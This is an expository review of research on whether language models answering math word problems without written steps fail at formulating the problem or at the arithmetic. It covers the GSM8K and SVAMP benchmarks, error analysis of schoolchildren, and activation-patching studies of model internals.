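# Separating problem formulation from arithmetic when language models answer word problems without written reasoning

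## Word problems, written steps and the two stages of solving

A math word problem is a short story in ordinary language that ends in a question with a numerical answer. Computer scientists have written programs to solve such problems since the 1960s. Today these programs are mostly large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers often treat a model's score on word problems as a measure of its ability to reason. They usually score each answer only by checking whether the last number in the model's output matches the answer key.

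That comparison measures two abilities at once. *Foundation of Intelligence* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, illustrates word problems with one about Weng, who earns $12 an hour babysitting. The solver must find her pay for 50 minutes of work. The first stage, *formulation*, is turning the story into a mathematical relation. Fifty minutes is 50/60 of an hour, so Weng's pay is 12 × (50/60). The second stage, *computation*, is working out the value of that formula, which is $10.

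Either stage can fail alone. A model that answers 600 has probably multiplied 12 by 50 correctly but used the wrong formula, because it ignored the units. A model that answers 9.60 may have had the right formula but rounded 50/60 to 0.8. Comparing these answers with the answer key shows that both are wrong, but not which stage failed. A bad solution can also be marked right. For example, subtracting 50 from 60 gives the correct answer, 10, but has nothing to do with Weng's wages.

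### Tokens, forward passes and written steps

Language models process text as tokens, which are short chunks such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a few digits. To produce the next token, the network converts the text so far into lists of numbers and sends them through a fixed stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below. One run through the stack is called a forward pass, and it produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software uses these scores to pick a token, appends it to the text, and starts the next pass.

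The fixed stack of layers limits how much work the model can do in sequence. If the second step of a calculation needs the result of the first, the model has to finish the first step in a lower layer. Later passes don't remove this limit by themselves. They can use internal states from earlier passes, but a state from layer 20 is available only to the layers above 20. Only the token that the model has just written goes back in at the bottom.

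This is why it matters whether a model writes out its work. Written steps, also called chain-of-thought (CoT), let the model store an intermediate result in the text and use it again. For example, the model might first write that Weng earns 12/60 = 0.2 dollars a minute. Later passes then take the 0.2 as input and have the whole stack of layers available to compute 0.2 × 50.

With direct answering, the "10" has to come straight after the question. A short answer takes a single forward pass. A longer number may take several tokens, and so several passes, but its digits hold only pieces of the answer and no intermediate results. The network may well represent something equivalent to 0.2 for a few layers, but the model can't write that value out and use it in a later step. A model that reasons at length in text hidden from the user, then gives a one-word reply, is using written steps. Cheng,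 Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, limited their study of the network's internals to problems of one or two steps, because models often fail even simple problems that need several calculations in one pass.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI made an early measurement of how much accuracy falls when a model doesn't write out its steps. They trained a model with 6 billion parameters on grade-school problems. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out full solutions, but only 5.2% when it was trained to give just the final answer. Both scores are now of historical interest, and the gap doesn't isolate the effect of written steps. The models that wrote out solutions could call a calculator in the middle of a line, which a model that writes only the answer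 presumably could not do.

Written steps also leave evidence of how a model reached its answer. In one problem from the same paper, Jeff and Brad divide $100 so that Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, which means Jeff should get $80. One model took the whole $100 to be Brad's share and answered 400, a failure of formulation. A larger model correctly set up 5x = 100 but then made an arithmetic error, writing x = 25 and answering 100. Its calculator didn't prevent the error because the model passed it the bare number 25 instead of the division. The written steps show which stage failed in each solution. If the models had answered directly, a reader would have only the answers 400 and 100.

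### GSM8K, SVAMP and the final answer

The problem about Jeff and Brad comes from GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school problems that Cobbe and colleagues released with their paper. About 7,500 are for training and 1,000 for testing. In a typical problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find the total. This takes two steps, 48/2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72. The problems take 2 to 8 steps and need only the four basic operations. Contractors wrote the problems and worked solutions, and other contractors solved the problems again as a check.

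SVAMP is older by a few months and its problems are shorter. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021), in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?*, built it because they suspected that existing solvers were succeeding without understanding the problems. They removed the question from each test problem, leaving only the story, and the best solver still got 77.7% right on one standard collection and 64.4% on another. A solver can't formulate a problem without the question, so these solvers were relying on patterns in the stories that tended to go with particular formulas.

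Patel and colleagues built SVAMP by rewriting 100 one-step problems by hand into 1,000 variants. Some variants ask a different question about the same story. Others reverse what is known and unknown, or add a number that the answer doesn't depend on. For example, a problem in which Jack has 142 pencils and gives 31 to Dorothy gains the detail that Dorothy already had 50. The formulas have one or two operators, 1.24 on average, and 281 of the 1,000 problems involve added irrelevant information. Later studies often describe SVAMP, slightly inaccurately, as a set of one-step problems with distractors. The best solver of 2021 answered 43.8% of the problems correctly, and 30.8% with the questions removed.

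That 43.8% measures formulation almost entirely, while a language model's accuracy on SVAMP today reflects both formulation and arithmetic. The solvers in the study produced a formula, and ordinary software evaluated it. Patel and colleagues compared the result with the answer key and called the score "execution accuracy", but the solver itself did no arithmetic. As Huang and colleagues recount, the neural solvers of that generation generally put out formulas, whereas language models often put out reasoning in prose. The scoring rule hardly changed, but the model now had to do the arithmetic as well.

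Cobbe and colleagues scored GSM8K solutions by the final answer alone, but they supplied a calculator because they had noticed that their models often miscalculated. A year later, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad suite of benchmarks, included GSM8K without the calculator, so the models did their own arithmetic, and an answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the reference. Final-answer scoring is attractive because a program can compare two numbers instantly, whereas correct solutions can be worded in many ways. In 2025 Cheng and colleagues still described it as the predominant standard.

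Grading by the final answer is slightly unreliable even as a test of whether a model solved the problem. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning. The answer key can also be wrong. They estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, and one of the three problems they print as examples seems to be among them. Six people at a party drink from 36 sodas; three of them have 3 each, two have 4 each, and one has 5. They drink 22 sodas, which leaves 14. The reference solution adds an extra 3 to the number drunk and gives 11, so a model that solved the problem correctly would be marked wrong.

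### The conjunctive assumption

Dividing the work into two stages leads naturally to the conjunctive assumption, which is that a solver gets a problem right only if it succeeds at both. Cheng and colleagues, who test each stage with its own tasks, write this as T = s₁ ∩ s₂, where T is the whole task and s₁ and s₂ are the two skills.

Suppose a model formulates 60 problems out of 100 correctly, and can carry out the computation for 30 of the 100. Its final-answer accuracy cannot exceed 30%, however good its formulation is, because each solved problem has to be among those 30. It reaches 30% only if the model also formulated every one of the 30. If success at one stage is independent of success at the other, then 60% of the 30 will have the right formula, and accuracy is 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. In the worst case the 30 all fall among the 40 problems that the model misunderstood, and accuracy is zero.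 Writing F for the success rate of formulation, C for that of computation and A for final-answer accuracy:

max(0, F + C − 1) ≤ A ≤ min(F, C), and A = F × C under independence.

Assuming that success at one stage is independent of success at the other is convenient but probably wrong. A problem with more steps tends to have both a longer text and more arithmetic. *The interaction of linguistic and arithmetic factors affects adult performance* (Daroczy, Meurers and colleagues, 2020) points out this confound in research on human solvers. If the same problems are hard at both stages, the successes overlap more than they would by chance, and accuracy is between 18% and 30%.

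Final accuracy alone does not determine the accuracy of each stage. If the stages succeed independently, an accuracy of 18% fits a model with 60% formulation and 30% computation accuracy, one with the reverse, or one with 90% and 20%. These models need different remedies. In the first, perfect computation would raise accuracy from 18% to 60%, while perfect formulation would raise it only to 30%, so computation is the *bottleneck*, the stage whose repair would help most. To identify the bottleneck, a researcher needs to measure at least one stage separately.

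The ceiling holds only if the assumption does. Weng's 60 − 50 violates it slightly, because the wrong formula gives the right answer. Statistical models of slips and guesses are designed to handle such cases.

### The same separation in schoolchildren

Education researchers had reached this point by 1977, when the Australian language educator M. Anne Newman published a procedure for finding out why a pupil got a written problem wrong. Ellerton and Clements (1992), in *Implications of Newman Research for the Issue of "What Is Basic in School Mathematics?"*, set out its five stages: reading the problem, comprehending it, transforming it into a mathematical strategy, applying the necessary process skills, and encoding the answer in writing. An interviewer goes through the failed problem with the pupil, making one request for each stage (the second is "Tell me what the question is asking you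 to do"), and notes the first stage at which the pupil fails. Comprehension and transformation together correspond roughly to formulation, and process skills to computation. Newman also made the conjunctive assumption that failure at any stage prevents a satisfactory solution, with the same exception for faulty reasoning that reaches one by chance.

Newman traced 13% of errors by 124 low-achieving sixth-graders to reading, 22% to comprehension and 12% to transformation, so nearly half occurred before any calculation. In five later studies from Asia and Papua New Guinea, that share was over 60%. Ellerton and Clements conclude that schools drill arithmetic too much and neglect the language of problems.

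The figures are somewhat biased toward that conclusion, because most of these studies classified each error by the first step the pupil failed. If a pupil misunderstood the question and would also have got the subtraction wrong, only the comprehension error was recorded. One researcher, Casey, changed the procedure in 1978. *A Revaluation of Newman's Error Analysis* describes how Casey's interviewers noted a comprehension error, explained the question, and let the pupil continue, so that one problem could reveal several failures.

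It can also be hard to tell where one stage ends and the next begins. Ellerton and Clements reprint an interview with an 11-year-old girl who had been asked how much of a pizza two people ate if one had a quarter and the other two-thirds, and had answered "All". She correctly told the interviewer that the problem called for addition, but then went wrong with a diagram of the slices. Ellerton and Clements class this as a transformation error because her strategy was inadequate. Someone who considers the formulation complete at 1/4 + 2/3 would call it a computation error.

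The stage at which pupils fail depends heavily on the question. Ellerton and Clements (1996), in *Newman Error Analysis*, gave 206 seventh-graders in Malaysia and Australia the same 24 questions. On the bare subtraction 940 − 586, 35% of the Australian pupils' errors were in process skills and none were in transformation. On a question that asked how many boys were in a room of 20 boys and girls with 4 more girls than boys, 86% of the Australians' errors were in transformation and none were in process skills. The story format does not explain the difference, because a third question, about 950 students of whom 587 were present, produced errors much like those on the bare subtraction. A test made up of only one of these kinds of question would have missed the main difficulty pupils had with the other.

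Other work supports treating the two abilities as distinct, though related. Treutlein (2026), in *Fluency Is Good, but Comprehension Is Better*, cites research on children with poor reading comprehension who calculate as well as their classmates but do worse on word problems. In a study of 200 sixth-graders, *Solving Arithmetic Word Problems* (1984), reading and computational ability together accounted for 54% of the variation in accuracy. Reading alone accounted for 14%, computation alone for 8%, and the remaining 32% was common to both. These figures describe differences between pupils rather than between problems, so they do not directly test the product rule, but the large overlap is another reason not to assume independence.

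The result hardest to reconcile with a simple two-stage picture comes from high-school algebra students. *The Real Story Behind Story Problems* (Koedinger and Nathan, 2004) describes an earlier experiment that fits the picture, in which first-graders solved 27% of a certain type of comparison story and 100% of the matching sums, such as 6 − 2. The paper then reports a test of 76 high-school students on stories and on equations with the same underlying mathematics. They got 66% of the stories right and 43% of the equations. A second group of 171 students scored 70% and 42%. If solving the equation were simply the second half of solving the story, students could not have done better on the stories than on the equations. But many students had trouble reading algebraic notation and solved the stories without writing an equation, either by working backwards from the final amount or by guessing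 and checking. Their scores on the equations therefore did not limit their scores on the stories.

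## Testing formulation and computation separately on grade-school problems

Cheng and colleagues (EMNLP, November 2025) measured formulation and computation separately on the GSM8K test problems and all of SVAMP. They tested open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families.

They concluded that models answering directly fail mostly at computation, and can formulate many problems they cannot solve. They also concluded that written steps help mainly with computation and only a little with formulation. The evidence for the claim about direct answering is fairly good, though it has a gap. The evidence for the claim about written steps is much weaker, because the test of formulation is harder than formulation itself.

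### Four tasks from one problem

Every problem yields four tasks. For Weng's babysitting they look like this:

| Task | What the model reads | Correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. How much does she earn? | 10 |
| Arithmetic only | What is the value of 12 × (50/60)? | 10 |
| Formula with numbers | The original story | 12 × (50/60) |
| Formula with letters | Weng earns $x an hour and babysits for y minutes. How much does she earn? | x × (y/60) |

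The arithmetic task has no story, so a wrong answer is a failure of computation. The formula tasks need no calculation. Their prompts request an expression with suitable brackets and specify that the model need not simplify it. The model still has to supply facts missing from the story, such as the 60 minutes in an hour, so a 60 appears even in the letter formula.

The models attempted each task under two instructions, one to answer without showing any reasoning and the other to think step by step before answering. The prompts contained no solved examples.

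The version with letters is necessary because a program can check a formula made of numbers only by its value, so it would accept 60 − 50 for Weng's pay. A model could also do the arithmetic along the way and write 10 × 1, or just 10. With letters, the program can reject 60 − y because it is not equivalent to x × (y/60), and the model has nothing to calculate.

### Making and scoring the letter versions

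SVAMP comes with a formula for each problem, so Cheng and colleagues only had to replace the numbers with letters in both the story and the formula. For example, Paco has x salty cookies and y sweet ones, and eats z sweet and u salty. The question is how many salty cookies he has left. The sweet cookies are irrelevant, so the reference expression is x − u.

GSM8K has worked solutions but no single formula per problem. Cheng and colleagues therefore gave each problem and its solution to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which rewrote the story with letters in place of numbers, wrote a formula using those letters, and listed the number each letter stood for. A program put the numbers back into the formula, evaluated it with sympy (a Python library for algebra), and compared the result with GSM8K's answer. Where the two differed, the researchers reviewed the item and corrected it by hand.

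This procedure checks the formula but not whether the new story makes sense. In one problem, Harriet is half the age of Zack, which becomes "Harriet is y the age of Zack" in the letter version. The formula passes because substituting y = 1/2 gives the right average age, but a reader has to guess that y is a fraction.

Another printed example, about a drink that is two-thirds water, appears to fail the check. The rewritten story describes the drink as "y% water" and the formula divides by 100, but the list still gives y as 2/3. Substituting the listed values gives 0.15 liters of water instead of 15. The formula fits the rewritten story, so the error would not have made the scoring unfair.

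Three of the tasks were simple to score. For the original and arithmetic tasks, a program took the number that followed a marker in the output, removed any units, and compared it with the reference. For formulas with numbers, sympy compared the values.

Letter formulas were harder to score because models express them in many ways, sometimes inside a sentence. Cheng and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each formula was equivalent to the reference expression. They also labeled 120 outputs themselves, and its judgments matched their labels on 94%.

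The two disagreements that they print are both cases where the judge was too lenient. It accepted 12y in place of (12/x)y, which ignores a quantity altogether. It also accepted xz(1 − y/100) in place of xz(1 − y)/100. With x = 50, y = 20 and z = 2, these give 80 and −19. The judge's instructions may be to blame for this one, because they include a worked example that wrongly declares almost the same pair equivalent. (If the story was about a discount of y percent, the model's formula was actually the right one and the reference was wrong.)

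Formulas can also be compared without a judge model. Gaur and Saunshi (2023), in *Reasoning in Large Language Models Through Symbolic Math Word Problems*, had already made a version of SVAMP with letters in place of numbers and tested GPT-3 on it. They counted two formulas as equivalent if they gave the same values for 20 random sets of numbers. This test would have distinguished the formulas in both pairs above.

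Their method needs a clean formula, but extracting one from a model's prose was difficult. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-3 scored 64.2% on letter problems if a program tidied the extracted answers, and 48.8% otherwise. The same tidying made a difference of only 3 points on ordinary problems with numbers. Scores on letter problems therefore depend noticeably on how the researchers process the model's output.

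### Results on GSM8K

Answering directly, Llama 8B wrote a correct letter formula for 45.7% of the GSM8K problems, Qwen 7B for 61.5%, and Qwen 32B for 76.8%. Cheng and colleagues found that the models generally did better on the formula tasks than on the arithmetic or the original problems.

Written steps raised scores by an average of 62.8 percentage points on the original problems, 58.7 on arithmetic, 17.6 on formulas with numbers, and 6.7 on formulas with letters.

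No score can exceed 100%, so an average gain of 58.7 points on arithmetic means that the models averaged at most 41.3% when they answered directly, even though expressions like 12 × (50/60) contain no word problem to interpret. Under the conjunctive assumption, a model's accuracy on the original problems cannot exceed its accuracy on the arithmetic.

In an independent study, *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) measured the final-answer accuracy of three similar models on the first 800 GSM8K test problems, with and without written steps. Kurtulush cut off direct answers after 32 tokens, which would leave room for a very short calculation but not for a worked solution. Written steps raised accuracy by an average of 60.6 points, close to the 62.8 that Cheng and colleagues found.

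The table combines Kurtulush's scores for final answers with Cheng and colleagues' scores for formulas written with letters. The two sets of scores are not exactly comparable, because Kurtulush used a subset of the problems and the Llama 3.1 release, but the differences of interest are large.

| Model | Final answer, direct | Final answer, written steps | Letter formula, direct | Letter formula, written steps |
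|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 13.8% | 73.6% | 45.7% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.1% | 91.1% | 61.5% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 39.9% | 93.8% | 76.8% | about 78% |

When answering directly, Qwen 32B gets the letter formula right on 76.8% of problems and the final answer right on 39.9%. Even if it can formulate every problem it solves, it can write the formula but not give the answer on about 37% of problems. The same subtraction gives 38% for Qwen 7B and 32% for Llama 8B. These minimums don't depend on the conjunctive assumption. Llama 8B's 13.8% accuracy on final answers therefore greatly understates how well it understands grade-school stories.

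### Why SVAMP looks different

On SVAMP, the models again did better on the formula tasks than on the original problems, but by a smaller margin. Even the Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters did well on the arithmetic. The models, including these small ones, often scored higher on it than on the formulas or the original problems, so formulation was the bottleneck in those cases.

The likely reason is the number of steps. A model can do a single operation such as 76 − 25 in one forward pass, and most SVAMP problems need only one. In GSM8K problems, the later steps usually depend on the results of earlier ones. Kurtulush found that accuracy on direct answers fell steadily as the number of dependent steps rose, while accuracy with written steps hardly changed.

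*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) shows more cleanly how much one extra step lowers accuracy. It used GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8K problems into templates and fills them with new names and numbers. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than those in the table, solved 24.1% of these problems when it answered directly. Adding a clause that required one more operation to each problem lowered its score to 6.8%. Adding a clause of about the same length that required no calculation left the score at 23.7%, so the extra text did not cause the drop. When the model wrote out its steps, the additional operation lowered accuracy only from 95.0% to 91.2%.

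An additional operation makes both formulation and computation harder, so this experiment doesn't show which stage failed. It does show how steeply direct accuracy can fall from a set of one-step problems to a set with problems of up to eight steps. A finding about the bottleneck on GSM8K therefore can't be applied to other problems without a new test. For instance, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Abstract to Contextual* that most errors on competition problems rewritten as stories came from wrong formulation.

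### Changing the letters

If the letter task measures formulation, the choice of letters in the story should not matter. Cheng and colleagues tested this on two models. In one version they reversed the order of the letters, so that Weng earned $y an hour for x minutes. In another they replaced them with random letters.

| Model and condition | Usual letters | Reversed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
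| Llama 8B, direct | 45.7% | 42.8% | 41.0% |
| Llama 8B, written steps | 56.7% | 51.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, direct | 61.5% | 61.9% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, written steps | 74.7% | 74.8% | 71.9% |

Cheng and colleagues describe the task as relatively robust to these changes. That is fair for the claim that the models formulate more problems than they solve, because a shift of 3 to 5 points is small next to a gap of more than 30. Such shifts matter more for the claim about written steps, because writing out steps raised scores on letter formulas by an average of 6.7 points, and reversing the letters lowered Llama 8B's score by 4.9 points when it wrote out steps.

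GPT-3's accuracy also depended on which letters were used as variables. Gaur and Saunshi got about 64% with either w, x, y, z or p, q, r, s, but 58.4% with i, j, k, l. They suggest that the training data contained fewer problems with those last four letters as variables. Their sample was only 150 problems, so the drop amounts to about nine problems.

### A formula takes more forward passes than an answer

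The formula score and the final-answer score aren't directly comparable, because a model answering directly gets more forward passes to write a formula than to write a number. Weng's pay, 10, takes one token or perhaps two, while the formula x × (y/60) takes about seven, each with its own forward pass. Kurtulush notes that a short output limit only stops a model from writing down intermediate results and reading them back, and doesn't restrict it to a single pass.

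A model that writes a formula can read back the terms it has already written. In the problem about ages, Adrian is x times as old as Harriet, Harriet is z, and the model must find the average age of the two of them and Zack in three years. The reference expression is (x·z + z + z/y + 9)/3. A model can write x·z for Adrian, then z for Harriet, and only then work out that Zack is z/y, so it never needs to have the whole formula ready at once. A model that answers the original numerical question directly has to find all three ages, add nine years, and divide by three before it writes 45.

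The formula score therefore measures formulation with some written working. When Llama 8B answers directly, it may never form the relation that it could have written out in a dozen tokens. The wrong answer would then be partly due to a failure of formulation, even though the model passes the formulation test on that problem.

The arithmetic scores are still valid because they don't rely on the formula tasks. In the arithmetic task, the model is given the correct formula and needs no more output tokens than in the original task. The models still averaged at most 41.3%, so weak computation alone is enough to keep direct accuracy low.

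We don't yet know how much fixing the arithmetic would help. The letter scores suggest that perfect arithmetic within a forward pass would raise Llama 8B's direct accuracy from about 14% to about 46%, but only if the model formed the right relation internally as often as it writes one out. Cheng and colleagues found evidence in the network's layers that models choose the operation before they compute the result, but only for problems with one or two operations.

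### Points gained and errors removed

The gain was larger on arithmetic (58.7 points) than on letter formulas (6.7 points) partly because the models started much lower on arithmetic. A model that already writes 76.8% of the formulas correctly can gain at most 23.2 points.

With written steps, Llama 8B's score on letter formulas rose from 45.7% to 56.7%, so its error rate fell by about a fifth, from 54.3% to 43.3%. Qwen 7B's error rate fell by about a third. Qwen 32B's score rose by only about a point, which eliminated about one error in twenty.

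Kurtulush's figures imply that written steps removed 69% of Llama 8B's errors on final answers and nearly 90% of both Qwen models' errors. This matches the order that Cheng and colleagues report, with written steps helping final answers much more than letter formulas. But "limited impact" describes the 32B model better than it describes the two smaller ones, which both gained more than the average of 6.7 points.

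The gain on formulas with numbers is harder to interpret. It was 17.6 points, more than twice the gain on letter formulas, although both tasks are supposed to measure formulation. A model that can write out steps may do some of the arithmetic, and the program then accepts its partly worked formula because the value is right. It may also be that written steps help a model turn an ordinary story into a formula, and that the letter version captures only part of this benefit. The two scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

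### Solving more problems than the model can formulate

The letter task has a more serious problem. Under the conjunctive assumption, a model can't solve more problems than it formulates correctly. Yet written steps raised Llama 8B's score on the original problems by 64.8 points, so it solved at least 64.8% of them with steps. It wrote correct letter formulas for only 56.7% with written steps, so it solved at least 8% of the problems while failing their letter versions.

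That is the minimum based on the study's own figures. With Kurtulush's scores, the excess is about 17 points for Llama 8B and 16 for each Qwen model.

Mistakes by the judge model are unlikely to account for this. Even if the judge was wrong on 6% of outputs and every mistake was to reject a correct formula, correcting them all would raise Llama 8B only to 62.7%, which is still too low. In the mistakes that Cheng and colleagues print, the judge instead accepts incorrect formulas. Lucky answers like 60 − 50 for Weng's pay do occur, but it would take about one in every six problems to explain the larger gaps.

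The better explanation is that the letter task demands more than formulation, because the model has to give one expression for the whole problem. In the problem about Natalia's clips, a model working with numbers can write the two steps separately and never has to combine them into 48 + 48/2. Similarly, the algebra students Koedinger and Nathan tested solved stories more often than the matching equations. Some of the letter stories are also awkward to read, like the one in which Harriet is "y the age of Zack". GSM8K has been public since 2021, so the models may have been trained on some of the original problems but not the letter versions.

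GPT-3 scored similarly on the number and letter versions of SVAMP problems, but its answers to the two versions of a problem often disagreed. Gaur and Saunshi found that, with step-by-step prompting, it solved 68.9% of the problems with numbers and 64.2% of those with letters. When they put each problem's numbers into the model's letter formula, the result matched the model's own numerical answer only 51.2% of the time.

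Correct answers to the two versions of a problem must match, so GPT-3 got both right on at most 51.2% of the problems. It got only the number right on at least 17.7% and only the formula right on at least 13%, so it was often treating the two versions as different problems.

Accuracy on the letter version also depended on how the problem was presented. It rose from 64.2% to 71.7% when Gaur and Saunshi first showed GPT-3 the problem with numbers and GPT-3's own solution, with an extra prompt to copy the earlier answer if the two answers still disagreed. GPT-3 had to find the same relation as before, so the original score had understated what it could formulate.

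This affects the two conclusions differently. For direct answering, Cheng and colleagues argue that models are better at formulation than their final answers suggest. A formulation test that is too hard makes models look worse at formulation than they are, so this error biases the results against that conclusion and doesn't undermine it.

Qwen 7B solves 91% of the problems when it writes out its work, so apart from a few lucky answers it must be formulating about 91% of them correctly, rather than the 75% measured by the letter task. If its letter score for direct answering, 61.5%, is about right, written steps improve its formulation by around 30 points instead of 13. If using letters lowers the direct score by the same amount, the true gain could still be around 13 points. The study shows that written steps greatly improve computation, but not that they do little for formulation.

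### Stated limits and a reply

Cheng and colleagues note that they used only English problems and only two stages, and that a finer division might be more informative. Both test sets are public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, so other researchers can check the scores or test newer models. The page, *Disentangled-Math-Reasoning*, has about 1,320 items based on GSM8K and 1,000 based on SVAMP, and it links to the code.

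Qu and Gomes take up the suggestion of a finer division and split the work into four stages: extracting the quantities and their relationships from the story, choosing the operations, putting the numbers into the plan, and calculating. Cheng and colleagues' letter and number formulas test the first three stages together.

Qu and Gomes's main criticism is that the evidence for two stages inside the network comes from artificial one-step problems answered directly. This criticism doesn't apply to the scores on the four tasks. But they also ran an experiment that is relevant to those scores, because it made formulation harder without adding any necessary arithmetic.

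The researchers gave each GSM-Symbolic problem an extra clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. For comparison, they made another version with a neutral clause containing the same numbers.

| Llama-3.3-70B | No added clause | Neutral clause | Misleading clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 24.1% | 17.4% | 14.0% |
| Written steps | 95.0% | 89.8% | 78.0% |

With written steps, the misleading clause lowered the model's score by 17 points. Gemma-2-9B, a smaller Google model, fell from 85.9% to 55.6%. The correct calculation was the same in every version, so computation is unlikely to explain these losses. Qu and Gomes attribute them to the stage where the model chooses its operations.

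The clause also lowered Llama's accuracy when the model answered directly, from 24% to 14%. Cheng and colleagues found computation to be the main obstacle in direct answering, but even there, one misleading sentence in the story caused formulation errors on about two-fifths of the problems Llama would otherwise have solved.

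## Evidence from inside the model: the operation is chosen before the result is computed

Because the formula scores come from separate prompts, they can't show whether a model forms the same relation when it answers directly. The model might produce a likely number from the story's wording without representing an operation. The conjunctive assumption would then be wrong for direct answers, and the formula scores would explain little about why those answers fail.

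Cheng and colleagues looked inside the network as it answered one-step word problems. They found that it represents the operation a few layers before it computes the result, and that replacing the operation in those layers changes the result to match the new operation. This is good evidence that formulation comes before computation within a single forward pass, at least for one-step problems. The evidence is much weaker for longer problems, which include all of GSM8K.

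### The stories and the last token

Cheng and colleagues made 3,600 stories by filling 1,200 templates with names and whole numbers up to 50. A language model wrote the templates in pairs that differ in little except the operation, and they cover eight formulas, from x + y to x − y − z. In one pair, somebody finds x seashells at the beach, then either finds y more the next day (addition) or loses y of them to the tide (subtraction).

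At least one printed pair has its labels swapped. A story about saving y gigabytes of photos to a disk with x gigabytes free is labelled addition, and its partner, in which cloud storage adds y gigabytes, is labelled subtraction. Errors like this would probably weaken the effects below rather than create them.

All the measurements concern the last token of the prompt, because the network predicts the answer from its internal state there. Each layer adds to that state twice. An attention block first brings in information from earlier tokens, such as the numbers in the story, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block then processes what is already there. Information from the story can reach the last token only through attention, so researchers can look for the layers where the operation and the numbers arrive.

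### Reading the state: logit attribution

At the top of the stack, the network scores each token in its vocabulary by comparing its final state with a stored vector for that token. These scores are called logits. Logit attribution makes the same comparison early, using the state from a middle layer:

logit(t) = W_U[t] · LN(h)

Here h is the state, LN is the network's usual rescaling step, and W_U[t] is the stored vector for token t. A high score for "+" at layer 14 means the state already points toward the plus sign, even though the network will output a number next.

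Cheng and colleagues tracked the scores of operator tokens such as "+" and "add", the two numbers in the story, and the answer. In Llama-3 8B, which has 32 layers, attention began to bring the operator to the last token around layers 13 and 14. The numbers followed at layers 15 and 16. From layer 18 on, the MLP blocks raised the answer's score.

These readings can mislead, because a network may hold information in a form that doesn't resemble any output token, or hold it without using it. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) reports similar readings from GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model with 44 layers, on bare sums. When the numbers were small, the correct answer was usually the top prediction by layers 32 to 34, but the plus sign didn't appear strongly until layer 36. The network is very unlikely to have selected addition after computing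 the sum, so the late plus sign probably doesn't show when it selected the operation.

On larger sums, logit attribution did not detect the plus sign until layer 37. But when Baeumel and colleagues replaced the output of the attention block at layer 14 with its output from the matching subtraction, the probability of the correct answer fell by more than 30%. The operation was therefore already affecting the answer more than 20 layers earlier.

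### Changing the state: activation patching

Activation patching is an intervention of this kind. It needs two stories that differ in one respect. Suppose that in the "clean" story somebody with 5 apples buys 3, so the answer is 8, and in the "corrupted" story they eat 3, so the answer is 2. The procedure has three runs:

1. Run the clean story and save the state at the last token after every layer.
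2. Run the corrupted story and measure how strongly the network prefers 8 to 2.
3. Run the corrupted story again, but overwrite the state at one layer with the saved clean state. Let the remaining layers finish, and measure the preference again.

The preference is a logit difference, LD = logit(8) − logit(2). The normalized patching effect is the share of the gap between the two stories that the patch closes:

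effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

For example, suppose LD is 6 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. If a patch at layer 13 raises it from −4 to 1, the effect is (1 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.5. An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change LD, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for 8. Repeating the third run for each layer shows at which layer the difference between "buys" and "eats" starts to matter at the last token. Cheng and colleagues also patched the attention and MLP outputs separately.

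To find where the numbers matter, they used pairs with the same operation but different numbers, such as 5 + 3 and 11 + 7.

The results for Llama agreed with the logit readings. The effect of the operation began to rise at around layer 13 and the effect of the numbers at layers 15 and 16, while the effect of the MLP blocks peaked at layer 18. The important measure is the layer where the effect begins. A large effect from patching the whole state at a late layer isn't informative, because by then the state contains the finished answer and the patch copies it across.

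### Moving addition into a subtraction problem

A more convincing test uses two stories that differ in both operation and numbers. The clean story amounts to 5 + 3 = 8 and the corrupted one to 11 − 7 = 4. If the network represents the operation separately from the numbers, there should be a few layers where a patch transfers the addition but not the 5 and 3. The later layers would then take 11 and 7 from the corrupted story and add them.

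| Layer of the patch | What the clean state should contain | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Neither the operation nor the numbers | 4 (11 − 7) |
| 13–14 | Addition | 18 (11 + 7) |
| 15–16 | Addition, with 5 and 3 arriving | Shifts from 18 to 8 |
| 18 and later | The result | 8 (5 + 3) |

Llama behaved similarly. The probability of 18 began to rise with patches at layer 13, peaked at layer 14, and fell once the clean numbers had arrived at layer 15. The boundaries aren't perfectly sharp, since the probability of 8 also began to rise at layer 13. It kept rising and was close to 1 by layer 18.

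Neither story's answer is 18, so the network can get 18 only by combining the addition from one story with the numbers from the other. A network that went straight from a story to a remembered answer would have no separate operation to transfer.

### Patching from a problem in letters

Cheng and colleagues then took the clean state from a story with letters instead of numbers, in which somebody has x apples and gives away y. At that point the network is about to write "x", the first token of x − y. The corrupted story calls for 5 + 3. The clean story contains no numbers, so if the patch makes the network answer 2, it must have transferred the subtraction.

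The probability of 2 rose from layer 13 and peaked at layer 15, where 2 became more likely than 8. Both became less likely with later patches, as one would expect, because the clean state increasingly favored "x" as the output. The patch worked about equally well whether the two stories were a matched pair or had unrelated templates. Patching in multiplication or division from letter stories also changed the answers to addition stories.

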